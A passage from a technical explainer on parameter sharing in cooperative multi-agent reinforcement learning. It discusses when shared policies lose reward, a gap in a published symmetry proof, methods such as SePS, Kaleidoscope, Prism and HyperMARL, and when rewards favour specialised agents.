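The theorem does not mean that a deterministic shared policy is good. In another of the paper's examples, ten robots each choose between a, b and c. They earn 1 if all choose a, 1 + ε if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. A shared policy that tries for the larger reward succeeds at most 38.7% of the time, so for small ε the best shared policy is for all of them to choose a. No small change by any group of robots improves on this policy, because the reward falls to 0 if one or two of them choose differently. The same holds for an ε as large as 1.5. A shared policy that tries for the reward of 2.5 then earns at most 0.97 on average, which is less than the 1 they earn by all choosing a, although separate policies could earn 2.5.

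Emmons and colleagues tested how often the best shared strategy is random, and so unstable, using GAMUT, a suite of programs that generate games for testing algorithms. They drew 100 games for every combination of two to five players and two to five actions. For each game, they ran two local search methods ten times each and kept the best shared strategy they found. In games with random payoffs, that strategy was random in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. It was never random in coordination games, where players get the highest payoffs when they all choose the same action.

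These percentages understate how often sharing parameters reduces reward. The payoffs in the random games depend only on how many players choose each action, so a game with five players and five actions has 126 possible outcomes. Separate policies can always reach the best one. A shared policy can reach it with certainty only if it is one of the five outcomes in which all players choose the same action, which happens in about 4% of such games. Sharing reduces the expected reward in the other 96%, even though the best shared strategy was random in only 47%. With two players and two actions, there are only three outcomes, and sharing reduces reward if the best one requires the players to choose different actions. That should happen in a third of games, close to the 36% in the experiment. Real tasks don't have random payoffs, so these percentages don't measure how common the loss is in practice.

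Emmons and colleagues also measured how much reward an unstable strategy can lose. In the games with a random optimum, they changed the payoffs by a vanishingly small amount, so that the players no longer had exactly the same interests, and then let every player switch to its best response simultaneously. In the worst case for each game, the expected reward fell by 56% to 90% on average. In the taxi game, this would be like both taxis acquiring a slight preference for driving home and then always driving home. This can happen only if the agents can change their strategies after deployment, since copies of a frozen network would keep choosing at random.

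### Games in which sharing is said to cost nothing

After Kuba and colleagues published Proposition 1, Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, set out to identify the tasks in which such losses cannot occur. They study teams in which every agent sees the full state and the team maximises the average of the agents' rewards. They call such a game *homogeneous* if it meets three conditions:

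1. All agents have the same set of actions. The state is a list of local states, one per agent, and all agents have the same set of possible local states.
2. Reordering the agents does not change the game. If the local states and actions swap places in the same way, the probability of the next state, reordered likewise, stays the same, and each agent's reward moves with it.
3. Each agent has an observation function that maps the state one-to-one to a common set of observations. If the agents' local states swap places, so do their observations.

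The third condition makes sharing plausible. Suppose robot 1 is at the door and robot 2 at the shelf, and each observes "I am here, my teammate is there". If the robots trade places, each sees exactly what the other saw before, so one network can instruct whichever robot is at the door. Chen and colleagues proved that in a homogeneous game, the best shared policy based on observations of this kind achieves as much reward as the best separate policies.

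Their main example is Cooperative Navigation, in which N agents spread out over a plane to cover N landmarks. They also list team sports without a goalkeeper, traffic with one type of vehicle, drone surveillance, and StarCraft battles where all allied units are the same type. Tasks where half the agents are small and fast and the other half are big and slow do not qualify, nor do StarCraft battles with several types of allied unit.

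### The problem of ties

The XOR game appears to meet all three conditions, although sharing halves its reward. Give each agent a local state that is always 0, so that the game has a single state, (0, 0). This check does not come from the paper, but it takes only a few lines:

- Both agents have the actions 0 and 1 and the same single local state, so the first condition holds.
- The game ends after one step whatever the agents do. Both receive 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match, and swapping the agents changes nothing. The second condition holds.
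- Each agent observes the single state. The map is one-to-one, because there is only one state and one observation, and swapping the local states leaves both observations as they were. The third condition holds.

By the theorem, a shared policy should therefore earn 1. It earns at most ½.

The error is in a step of the proof that swaps two agents, i and j. Because the game is the same after the swap, Chen and colleagues infer that there is an optimal joint policy in which agent i does in the original state what agent j does in the swapped one. But if both agents have the same local state, the swapped state is the original state. The step then assumes that some optimal policy gives both agents the same action probabilities, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove. Symmetry guarantees only that swapping the agents turns one optimal policy into another. In the XOR game, it turns (0,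 1) into (1, 0). Neither policy gives the agents the same action probabilities, and no factorised policy that does is optimal.

Wang and Lawry (2026) distinguish these two properties in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their definition, a swap of the agents' roles is a symmetry if the value of every decentralised policy carries over to the swapped policy. Two agents are of the same *structural type* if some symmetry takes one to the other. Agents of the same type can still have policies that change under the swap, as the best policies of the XOR players do. Wang and Lawry also show that a common reward does not make agents interchangeable. If both agents' reward is agent 1's action, they have the same interests, but only agent 1 affects the outcome.

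Chen and colleagues give the game from Proposition 1 as an example that their theorem excludes. They argue that it violates the third condition because its agents observe the raw state. However, with a single state made of identical local states, reordering the agents leaves the raw state unchanged, so the game doesn't violate that condition. With four or more agents, it fails the second condition instead. For example, if agents 2 and 3 swap actions, the winning joint action (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), which loses. With two agents, the game meets all the conditions. The task in which exactly half the agents must act meets them for any even team size, and so does the permutation game for any number of agents, as long as every local state is the same constant.

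The third condition has another problem with three or more agents. If two teammates of agent 1 swap local states, agent 1's observation must stay the same, but a one-to-one map must give different observations for different states. Both can hold only if the swap never changes the state, so each agent can have only one possible local state. Taken literally, the definition covers only games in which all agents are always tied. Chen and colleagues presumably mean that each agent's observation reveals the whole state except for which teammate is which, and their three-agent example works only on that reading.

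The definition appears to have no published correction, and researchers still use it. *MASkillBlender* (2026), a paper on teams of humanoid robots that move and handle objects together, restates it with the same conditions on states, rewards and observations.

The theorem becomes true if we also assume that no two agents ever have the same local state. For each set of states that differ only in the order of the agents, we can choose an optimal joint action for one state and reorder it to match the order of the agents in the others. By the second condition, the reordered actions are also optimal. Each agent's action then depends only on its own place in the arrangement, which it can observe, so all the agents can share one policy. If two agents have the same local state, this construction can give contradictory instructions, because swapping them leaves the state unchanged but may change the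 joint action. It still works if some optimal joint action gives such agents the same action, as when both taxis should drive to the same group.

Cooperative Navigation satisfies the extra assumption in practice. It resembles a permutation game with landmarks instead of numbers, but each agent observes its own absolute position, and two agents almost never start at exactly the same point. A shared policy can use these positions to decide who covers which landmark. The same is true of warehouse robots that know their position on a common map. But two robots that meet head-on in a straight aisle and see only what is in front of their cameras may receive identical images, and a shared policy cannot tell them apart from those images.

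Nearly identical inputs can also be a problem. A policy that sends one of two robots left and the other right, depending on which is a centimetre further north, has to change its output abruptly over a tiny difference in input. Neural networks can only approximate such jumps, so two robots in almost the same place will usually have almost the same action probabilities, and their chance of coordinating will be close to that of two robots with identical inputs.

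## Ways to let agents with shared parameters behave differently

Two warehouse robots that run the same network on the same input get the same action probabilities. Engineers can make them behave differently by adding something to the input, by using randomness, or by giving each robot some weights of its own. The smallest of these methods adds a few hundred weights to a shared network, and the largest needs more parameters than ten separate networks.

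### Identity inputs

An *agent identity input* identifies the agent whose action the shared network is computing. It is usually a one-hot encoding of the agent's index i, a list of n numbers with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. With ten robots, robot 3 receives 0010000000 along with its observation. The shared policy becomes π_θ(a | h, i).

In the XOR game, giving the shared network each agent's index is enough. Suppose the network has one weight per agent, −5 for agent 1 and 5 for agent 2, and chooses 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−weight). Agent 1 then chooses 1 with probability 0.007 and agent 2 with probability 0.993, so they win 98.7% of games. Increasing the magnitude of both weights can bring the win rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

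A large enough network with an index can represent any set of separate policies. Let f₁, …, fₙ be the networks of the separate policies, each of which turns a history into a score for every action, and let dⱼ be the j-th entry of the index. The shared network contains all n of them side by side and passes each score through a gate:

gⱼ = max(0, fⱼ(h) − C(1 − dⱼ)) − max(0, −fⱼ(h) − C(1 − dⱼ))

Here C is a constant larger than any score. If dⱼ = 1, the gate returns fⱼ(h). If dⱼ = 0, both maxima are 0 and so is the gate. The sum of the gates is therefore fᵢ(h), the score of the agent whose index is in the input. This network is slightly larger than the n separate ones together. Sharing reduces the number of parameters only when the agents' policies have something in common.

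Terry and colleagues, who call the method *agent indication*, prove a similar result without reference to networks. Their Lemma 1 covers games in which no observation can occur for more than one agent. Each observation then identifies the agent, so a single policy can apply that agent's own policy. (The paper's formula for the condition requires only that the agents' sets of observations differ, but the proof needs them to be disjoint.) It follows that one policy can be optimal for every agent (Corollary 1). Theorem 1 extends this to all games by replacing each observation ω of agent i with the pair (ω, i), which makes the agents' observations distinct and changes nothing else about the game. The argument also works for policies with memory, because tagging every observation also tags the history.

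Terry and colleagues prove only that an optimal shared policy exists. They present these results as a proof that agent indication lets training converge to optimal policies, but the proofs involve no training algorithm.

### Agents with different sensors or actions

An index alone does not help if the agents' observations or actions have different sizes, because a standard network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. Terry and colleagues solve this by *padding*. They add zeros to the shorter observations until all are as long as the longest, and the network uses the index to interpret each one. They argue, without a numbered theorem, that padding preserves optimality.

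When agents have different actions, the shared network can have one output for every action that any agent has, with each agent ignoring those it cannot take. Ten agents with five actions each, none in common, would need 50 outputs. Alternatively, the network can have only as many outputs as the largest action set. If a forklift has seven actions and the other robots have five, the network has seven outputs, and the other robots use the first five. The same output can then mean "raise the fork" for the forklift and something else for another robot. The probabilities of those robots' five outputs add up to one only if the network assigns zero probability to the other two, so in practice the software has to rescale them.

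There are many ways to add an agent's identity to an image observation. Terry and colleagues tested four in five games, with an unmarked image as a control, and included the choice in an automated search for the best training configuration. In *Prospector*, where two kinds of agent with different observations and actions collect gold and bank it, the three best configurations all added an entirely black or white layer to the image, and the best earned 40.1. The best configuration that used an inverted copy of the image earned 12.2. The *Prospector* results also show that a network can learn with padded inputs and outputs. In *Entombed*, an Atari game in which two identical agents cooperate, six of the ten best configurations did not mark the image at all. Terry and colleagues recommend starting with inversion because it worked adequately in every game, but their results suggest testing several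 markings for each task.

### What the theorems leave out

A network that can represent the best policies may still learn them slowly or not at all. The agent index enters the network only in the first layer, where it adds an agent-specific number to the input of each hidden unit. The agents share all other weights, so when they need opposite actions for the same observation, their updates pull those weights in opposite directions.

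Suppose two agents play the XOR game repeatedly and each observes both previous choices. In the simplest network, an agent's score for choosing 1 is the sum of three weights, one for each observed choice and one for the agent's own index. At some point in training, the updates raise agent 1's score and lower agent 2's, and each agent's update to each weight has size g. Both agents use the two observation weights, so their updates to those weights cancel. Only the index weights move, and each agent's score changes by g. With separate networks, all three weights would move and each score would change by 3g. If there were 16 observed choices instead of two, this step would be 17 times smaller with sharing than without it. A larger step size could compensate, but it would also magnify the updates on which the agents agree.

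*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of conflict in a repeated game with n agents and n actions. Each agent sees everyone's previous choices and earns 1/k if k agents, including itself, chose its action, so the average reward is the fraction of actions in use. After a short training run, a shared network given each agent's index scored 0.64 with two agents, 0.40 with four, 0.25 with eight and 0.13 with sixteen. Agents that choose at random would score 0.75, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.64, so the trained agents must often have been choosing the same action. Separate networks did better than the shared one, but with sixteen agents they only matched random choice, at 0.64.

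Two further results suggest that combining the index with the observation caused the trouble. In a one-shot version of the game, where there is nothing to observe, the network with an index stayed close to the best reward with up to 32 agents. In the repeated version, a network given only the index outperformed one given both the index and the observation at every team size. The measured cosine similarity of the agents' gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, was near zero for the index alone and negative for the combination. In the three-weight example, the similarity is 0 without the observation weights and −2/3 with them.

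A larger network does not necessarily help. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) trained ten agents on a task in which each must move to the landmark of its own colour without seeing that colour. The agent's index contains enough information for the task, but performance fell sharply once there were three colours. The network still failed to learn the task when they multiplied its 18,000 parameters by the number of colours. Tessera and colleagues later got a milder result with 15 and 30 agents. A shared network given an index nearly matched separate networks with three colours, but did much worse with five, where its return was −835 against −403. In the earlier test, the groups also had different observation spaces, which may have made the task harder.

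Theories that count parameters can miss interference. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) analyses how many samples training needs. For tasks whose parts depend on each other, the result includes the sum of all agents' effective parameter counts. Sharing parameters lowers that sum, though it changes only constant factors. But the analysis measures how many different policies the networks can represent, and interference arises while they are learning the right one.

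An index can also change how stable training is. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with one shared network to reach a common goal on grids of various sizes and densities. With an index, all agents often reached the goal on small, sparse grids and rarely did on large or crowded ones, while success fluctuated on grids in between. Without an index, the errors in the network's value estimates stayed small and steady, but the coordinated regime seen on small, sparse grids disappeared. Yamaguchi's explanation, that identical agents give each other an unchanging environment, is too strong, because the shared network still changes during training and every agent's environment changes with it.

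A one-hot index also ties the network to one team size. If engineers lengthen the vector for an eleventh robot, the weights for the new position will be untrained. The robot could reuse index 3, but it would then have the same action probabilities as robot 3 whenever the two see the same thing. If robot 3 breaks down, its share of the work may remain undone unless training included incomplete teams.

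A description of the agent's task can replace the index. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026), copies of one network pursue different targets. Each copy receives a vector describing its own target, such as the position and remaining lifetime of a request for food, and a summary of all the targets. The network learns to serve a given request regardless of which copy handles it, so a new request should not need an additional network input. But the copies now behave differently because they are assigned different targets, and some other part of the system has to assign them.

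### Differences that arise without an index

Robots often need no index because their observations already differ, as when each knows its position on a common map. However, a difference is useful only if the agents can tell how they differ. For example, if two robots meet and the one further north is supposed to go first, each must know both positions to tell whether it should go. A fixed index avoids this problem in a team of two because agent 1 knows that the other agent is agent 2.

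Agents with identical observations can still come to behave differently if they act randomly and remember what they did. In the repeated XOR game, two agents can flip coins until their choices differ and then stick to those choices, which takes two tries on average.

The method extends to the permutation game if agents can see which numbers the others chose. An agent that was the only one to choose its number keeps it, and the rest draw again from the remaining numbers. Two agents still need two rounds on average, three need 2.6 and four need 3.1. Four agents would need 10.7 rounds on average if all of them drew again after every failure, even those that had chosen a unique number.

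The agents must be able to tolerate failed rounds, and their policy must stay random while they are tied. If training has moved the probability of choosing 1 in a tie from 0.5 to 0.9, the choices differ in only 18% of rounds, and the agents need 5.6 rounds on average to break the tie. A deterministic policy never breaks it, so it is risky to switch to each agent's most probable action after training, as engineers often do. In the repeated game of Tessera and colleagues, shared networks without an index scored almost exactly 1/n, which is the score when all n agents choose the same action every time.

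### One network per group of agents

The remaining methods give agents some parameters of their own. Christianos and colleagues describe a restaurant run by robots, where cooks can learn from each other's experience in chopping vegetables but have little to learn from waiters. Their method, *selective parameter sharing* (SePS), automatically groups similar agents and trains one network for each group.

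Before reinforcement learning begins, the agents take random actions, and the algorithm trains two small networks on the recorded results. An encoder turns each agent's index into a short random vector z. A decoder receives z with the agent's observation and action, and predicts its reward and next observation. Since the decoder already has the observation and action, z is useful only for what distinguishes one agent from another, such as the colour of the landmark that earns it a reward. K-means clustering then groups agents with similar encodings, and the agents in each group share a network. Recording the random actions takes far less data than the training that follows. In the largest experiment, 200 agents of four types needed four networks instead of 200.

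SePS fixes the groups before the agents have learned anything, so it can fail to separate agents whose tasks are the same at first and diverge later. *Collaborative Training of Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Christianos, 2022) describes this weakness and suggests repeating the grouping with newer experience.

HetDPS, presented in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), groups agents to share networks and revises the groups throughout training. A network learns to predict the consequences of an agent's situation and action, given the agent's index, and represents each agent by a probability distribution. The distance between two agents is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. HetDPS averages this distance over situations that occurred during training.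 At regular intervals it calculates the distance between every pair of agents, clusters the agents again, and matches the new groups to the old ones to decide which network each agent inherits. The clustering determines the number of groups, so designers don't have to set it.

Hu and colleagues combined HetDPS with MAPPO and tested it in a colour-matching task with 15 or 30 agents and in eight StarCraft battles. They compared it with separate networks, full sharing with and without an index, SePS, and three other methods that adjust the sharing during training. HetDPS performed best or close to best in every task. On an easy map with three types of unit, the agents moved towards a single behaviour, while on a harder map with the same units, the measured differences between agents matched their unit types.

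HetDPS trained at 71% of the speed of full sharing. SePS reached 99%, and the two other methods that regroup agents during training reached 61% and 54%. The number of pairwise distances between agents also grows with the square of the team size, from 45 for ten agents to 499,500 for a thousand.

Regrouping more often made little difference. In the task with 15 agents and three colours, rewards ranged from −9.45 to −11.23 for intervals between 20 and 2,000 updates, with no trend. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method needs little tuning, but the agents in this task keep their colours, so one correct grouping would be enough. The experiment therefore does not test the case that worried Christianos.

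Grouping agents by what they can do and what earns them rewards does not solve the XOR game. The two players have the same actions, observations and reward, so any accurate grouping puts them together. They still need an index or some other way to break the symmetry between them.

### Masks on a common network

Agents can also use different parts of one network. In an early version called SNP, each agent loses a random set of neurons before training starts, and the sets never change. Li, Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Kaleidoscope*, let the agents learn which weights to use. Agent i's weights are

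θᵢ = θ₀ ⊙ Mᵢ

where θ₀ is the common set, Mᵢ is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The mask keeps a weight if its size exceeds a threshold that belongs to that agent and that weight. If a common weight is 0.4 and the thresholds of two robots are 0.3 and 0.5, the first robot uses the weight and the second treats it as zero. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the weights.

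Nothing in this scheme forces the masks to differ, so Kaleidoscope adds a term to the training objective that rewards differences between them, with larger weights counting for more. It also resets some of the weights that every agent has switched off, so that the network does not shrink. The term rewarding differences was the most important component. Without it, masking lowered performance, because each agent had a smaller network and gained too little to make up for it. In the full method, the masks cut the arithmetic per decision to 68% of what a shared network with an index needed on locomotion tasks, and to about 90% on the others.

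During training, however, Kaleidoscope stores a threshold for every weight and every agent. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, reduce this cost with the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

W = U diag(s) Vᵀ

This is a sum of simple matrices, one for each entry of s. Each responds to one pattern in its input, given by a column of V, and produces one pattern in its output, given by a column of U. The entry of s sets the strength of the response. All agents in Prism share the patterns, and each has its own mask on the strengths:

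mᵢ = max(0, s_norm − σ(tᵢ))

Here s_norm contains the strengths divided by the largest of them, tᵢ contains the agent's learned thresholds, and σ maps each threshold to between 0 and 1. The mask can weaken a pattern or switch it off. It applies to only part of the strengths, and all agents share the other 50% to 60%. Two additional terms in the objective reward different masks and keep the patterns nearly perpendicular. For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, an agent needs at most 64 thresholds, compared with 4,096 in Kaleidoscope.

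Kim and colleagues tested Prism on a food-collecting game, StarCraft battles and simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents. They compared it with separate networks, full sharing with and without an index, SePS, SNP, Kaleidoscope, and AdaPS, which combines groups with pruning. Prism matched or beat these methods on most tasks, and remained competitive when every method had half as many parameters. Prism also had a clear advantage in memory. With 16 agents, masks took up 94% of total memory for Kaleidoscope, 9% for SNP and 2% for Prism. With 1,024 agents, the figures were 99.9%, 32% and 15%.

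Some of Prism's advantage came from storing weights in decomposed form rather than from differences between agents. On the four-legged *Ant*, whose joints are divided among four agents, a shared network with an index improved when its weights were stored this way without masks. Adding masks and the reward for difference improved it further. Removing the reward for difference lowered performance substantially, as it did in Kaleidoscope. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to tune the proportion of common strengths for each task, and that they tested Prism only with algorithms that learn from stored past experience, which excludes MAPPO.

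### Networks that generate weights

HyperMARL uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork h_ψ takes a vector eᵢ that represents agent i and returns that agent's weights, θᵢ = h_ψ(eᵢ). The agent's own network then takes only that agent's observations as input. Training adjusts only ψ and, in one version, the vectors eᵢ.

In the linear version, eᵢ is the one-hot index, and the hypernetwork stores a full set of weights for each agent plus a common set that it adds to each. Without the common set, this would be the same as training separate networks. The three-weight XOR example shows the difference from an ordinary index. The agents' opposing updates still cancel on the common set, but each agent's own three weights all move, so its score changes by 3g, as it would in a separate network. In the other version, eᵢ is a learned vector, and all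 agents share what they learn through the hypernetwork's hidden layer.

The hypernetwork's gradient is a sum over agents of the product of two factors. One depends only on eᵢ and ψ, and the other averages over the agent's observations and actions. Tessera and colleagues credit this separation for HyperMARL's results, and tested this by also feeding the observation into the hypernetwork, which removes the separation. Performance dropped both on a task where four agents must each collect a different piece of food and on a simulated humanoid with 17 agents. On the food task, HyperMARL matched separate networks, while a shared network with an agent index fell short even with twice as much training or when enlarged to HyperMARL's parameter count. On the humanoid, HyperMARL was the only method with a shared actor to learn stably.

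HyperMARL was about level with the other partial-sharing methods. Its average return was slightly higher than SePS's on four colour-matching tasks, and it beat Kaleidoscope on three of four locomotion tasks and lost on the other. The confidence intervals overlapped in all eight comparisons. HyperMARL did this without forming groups beforehand or rewarding differences between agents. The learned vectors also adapted to the task. When four agents had the same goal, the cosine distance between their vectors fell slightly, from 1.0 to 0.88, and when their goals differed, it stayed at 1.01.

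HyperMARL can be sensitive to its settings. In a battle with 20 allied agents, its best configuration won 45% of the time and ordinary sharing won 42%. But HyperMARL won only 9% to 12% at the same learning rate when it had at least 64 hidden units and agent vectors of 64 numbers instead of 4.

### How many parameters each method needs

The table shows how the number of trainable parameters in one layer grows with the number of agents. The layer has 64 inputs and 64 outputs, and the count excludes bias terms. For the method that uses an agent index, this is the layer that receives the index.

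| | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| **One shared network** | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| **Shared network with index** | 4,736 | 68,096 |
| **Prism, no common strengths** | 8,896 | 72,256 |
| **Three groups (SePS, HetDPS)** | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| **Separate networks** | 40,960 | 4,096,000 |
| **Kaleidoscope** | 45,056 | 4,100,096 |
| **HyperMARL, linear** | 45,056 | 4,100,096 |
| **HyperMARL, one hidden layer** | 266,600 | 270,560 |

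The last row is calculated for agent vectors of 4 numbers and a hidden layer of 64 units. Almost all of its parameters connect the hidden layer to the 4,096 weights it generates, and each additional agent adds only 4. With 66 or more agents, this version therefore needs fewer parameters than separate networks.

This overhead falls mostly on the computer that trains the team. A robot needs only its own weights, whichever method produced them. HyperMARL's weights depend on the agent and not on what it observes, so engineers can run the hypernetwork once before deployment and install an ordinary network on each robot. Similarly, a robot trained with Kaleidoscope needs its masked network but not the thresholds. Under all of these methods, the robots still draw their actions independently.

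## Which tasks reward agents for behaving differently

Giving each agent its own weights takes extra memory, computation or training data, so it is worthwhile only in tasks where a team gets more reward when its members behave differently. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) use the shape of the reward function to predict which tasks these are.

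### Efforts, scores and rewards

In their model, n agents divide their effort among m tasks. Agent i puts effort rᵢⱼ into task j, and its efforts cannot add up to more than 1. An effort can stand for many things, such as troops sent to a battlefield or closeness to a goal. An *inner function* Tⱼ turns all the agents' efforts on task j into a score, and an *outer function* U combines the scores into the common reward:

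R = U( T₁(r₁₁, …, rₙ₁), …, Tₘ(r₁ₘ, …, rₙₘ) )

Neither function may depend on the order of its inputs or decrease when an input increases. In the warehouse, the tasks could be packing stations, and a robot's effort on a task could be the share of its shift that it spends at that station. If a station needs one robot to stay there, T is the maximum of the robots' efforts at that station. If orders can leave the building only when every station is running, U is the minimum of the stations' scores.

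Amir and colleagues compare the best reward when all agents split their effort identically, R_hom, with the best reward when each agent may choose its own split, R_het. The difference, ΔR = R_het − R_hom, is the *heterogeneity gain*.

Whether it is positive depends on how the functions respond to inequality. Suppose two robots together give a station one full shift. They can divide it as (1, 0), (0.7, 0.3) or (0.5, 0.5), from least to most even. A function is *Schur-convex* if its value never falls when the same total is divided more unequally, and *Schur-concave* if its value never rises. Either property is strict if the value changes whenever the division becomes more unequal. The sum of squares is strictly Schur-convex, and equals 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5). The sum of square roots is strictly Schur-concave, and equals 1 and 1.41 for the same divisions. A function that depends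 only on the total is both Schur-convex and Schur-concave.

Theorem 3.1 concerns tasks that score higher when a few agents do most of the work. If every inner function is strictly Schur-convex and the outer function rises whenever any score rises, then ΔR is positive, unless every optimal identical split puts all the effort into a single task. The proof starts with an optimal identical split across several tasks and reassigns effort so that the agents specialise while each task's total stays the same. No score falls and at least one rises, so the reward rises.

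An example with two agents and two tasks shows both the rule and its exception. Each agent has one unit of effort to divide between the tasks, and the inner function scores each task by summing the squares of the agents' efforts. If the outer function adds the two scores, the agents earn 2 whether they both work on the same task or take one each, so specialising brings no gain. If it adds the square roots of the scores, agents that split their effort identically always earn √2, about 1.41, while specialists still earn 2.

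By Theorem 3.2, the gain is zero if every inner function is Schur-concave. Whatever the initial splits, replacing each agent's effort on a task with the team average gives all agents the same split, keeps the totals unchanged, and lowers no score. The theorem covers a team version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which several colonels distribute troops over battlefields against a fixed opponent. The chance of winning a battlefield depends only on the total number of troops there, so the colonels can all use the same plan without loss. But if troops under two colonels fought less well together than the same number under one, the scores could become strictly Schur-convex and specialising could help.

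Theorem 3.3 assumes that the scores are non-negative, that they add up to the same constant however the agents split their effort, and that a task nobody works on scores zero. If the outer function is also strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero, because the reward is highest when one task has the whole score, which happens when all the agents work on that task.

### Four agents and four tasks

The minimum, the mean and the maximum are the simplest test cases. The minimum is Schur-concave, the maximum is Schur-convex, and the mean is both. Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply to the maximum because it is not strictly Schur-convex. For example, the efforts (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum. Amir and colleagues therefore work out all nine combinations directly. The table gives the gains for four agents and four tasks, first when agents can divide their effort freely and then when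 each must choose a single task.

| Outer function | Inner: minimum | Inner: mean | Inner: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 1 |
| **Mean** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| **Maximum** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

When four agents divide their effort among four tasks, an inner function can combine their efforts on each task into a task score, and an outer function can combine the task scores into a team score. If the inner function is the maximum and the outer function is the minimum, agents that must all split their effort identically can score at most ¼, by dividing it equally among the tasks. Four specialists, each working on a different task, score 1. If both functions are the maximum, specialising has no advantage, because one finished task is enough and all four agents can work on it together. If the inner function is the minimum, specialising never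 helps, because a task scores only as much as its least committed agent contributes.

The gain of 0.25 in the first row arises because each agent must choose one task, not because of curvature. Theorem 3.2 assumes that an agent can instead give a quarter of its effort to each task. The paper's general formula for divisible effort, (m − 1)/m, also requires at least as many agents as tasks. Two agents covering four tasks can give each task only ½, so the gain is 0.25 rather than the 0.75 given by the formula.

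Amir and colleagues trained teams on these one-step games with MAPPO for 12 million steps, with nine runs per game. In each game, they compared a team sharing one network with a team whose agents had separate networks. The agents in both teams received no observations. When each agent had to choose one task, the measured gains equalled the predicted 0.25, 0.75 and 1 in every run. When agents could divide their effort among tasks, the gains were 0.69 and 0.72, where the theory predicts 0.75.

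### Identical efforts and identical policies

Agents that share a policy can still put their effort into different tasks, because each samples its own action. If four agents each pick one of four tasks at random, they cover 4(1 − (¾)⁴) = 2.73 tasks on average. With the mean as outer function and the maximum as inner function, they earn 0.68, while four agents that all make the same choice earn 0.25. The gap between shared and separate policies is therefore 0.32, less than half of the 0.75 in the table. With the minimum as outer function, the problem becomes the permutation game, where the best shared policy succeeds 9.4% of the time, so the gap is 0.91 instead of 1.

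The discrepancy is much larger when agents outnumber tasks. If eleven agents each choose one of two tasks by flipping a coin, they leave a task empty once in 1,024 games on average. When the team earns 1 for covering both tasks, sharing a policy lowers its expected reward by about 0.001. But ΔR is 1, because eleven agents that all choose the same task always leave the other empty.

Amir and colleagues also tested this game and measured a gain of exactly 1.0, which is possible only if all eleven agents chose the same task. They do not report whether the shared team sampled its actions during evaluation, but the agents would all choose the same task if each took the network's most probable action. The gains of 0.75 and 1 with four agents also suggest that the evaluation used the most probable action.

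A positive ΔR still guarantees that a shared random policy without any distinguishing input earns less than the best separate policies. To match them, it would have to earn as much as they do in every game, including those in which all agents happened to make the same effort. Identical efforts would then be optimal, and ΔR would be zero. However, ΔR measures the size of the loss only if engineers remove the randomness after training.

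### Agents that have to move

In *Multi-goal-capture*, agents move across a plane towards goals and observe only the goals' positions relative to their own. With two goals at distances d₁ and d₂, an agent's effort on the first is d₂/(d₁ + d₂), which is 1 at that goal and ½ halfway between the two. Amir and colleagues trained teams for 30 million steps with each of the nine reward combinations. The gain was 0.21 with the minimum as outer and the maximum as inner function, 0.12 with the mean and the maximum, and at most 0.01 with the other seven combinations. When the outer function was the minimum and the inner the maximum, agents sharing a network both moved to the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks went to different goals.

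Some measured gains from separate policies were negative, as low as −0.08, under rewards that were highest when both agents went to the same goal. Separate policies cannot have a worse optimum than a shared one, because they can always be identical. *MD-BED* (2026), a paper on teams that design scientific experiments, states this as a corollary and adds that it has no bearing on how efficiently the policies learn. The negative gains reflect slower learning. In a one-step game in which eight agents earned 1 if they all picked the same one of eight tasks, separate networks ended 0.75 behind a shared network on average. Eight agents choosing at random all pick the same task only once in about two million games. Separate networks have to shift towards the same task one by one, whereas a change to a shared network shifts all eight agents at once.

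The advantage of separate networks also depended on what the agents could see. Amir and colleagues gave the agents in Multi-goal-capture a sensor that detected nearby teammates, and increased its radius in steps from 0 to 0.35. The advantage shrank as the radius grew and eventually disappeared, because agents with a shared network could then sense each other and head for different goals. The theory predicts when agents must act differently, but they need different networks to do so only if nothing in their inputs tells them apart.

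Two further tests used rewards that fit the model less closely. In a game of tag, two trained chasers pursued two escapees that followed fixed rules, and a chaser's effort on an escapee became 1 once it had caught that escapee. One chaser could catch both, so the limit on total effort does not strictly hold. The theory predicts that separate networks will bring a gain in three of the nine cases. The gain was 3.47 when the reward required both escapees to be caught, and 1.68 when the outer function was the minimum and the inner function was the mean. In the third case, the gain was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 1.44 across runs, so it is weak evidence either way. The other six gains were between −0.30 and 0. With eight chasers and three escapees, separate networks again did better under the first reward, by 1.24.

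In a football drill, one agent had to handle the ball while the other handled an opponent. Most of the reward came from moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the opponent away from it, and Amir and colleagues added a term with the inner and outer functions. The gain from separate networks was 1.76 with the minimum and maximum, and 1.18 with the mean and maximum. It was close to zero in two control cases where the theory predicts none, so the advantage of separate networks depended on the added term.

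### Searching for rewards that favour difference

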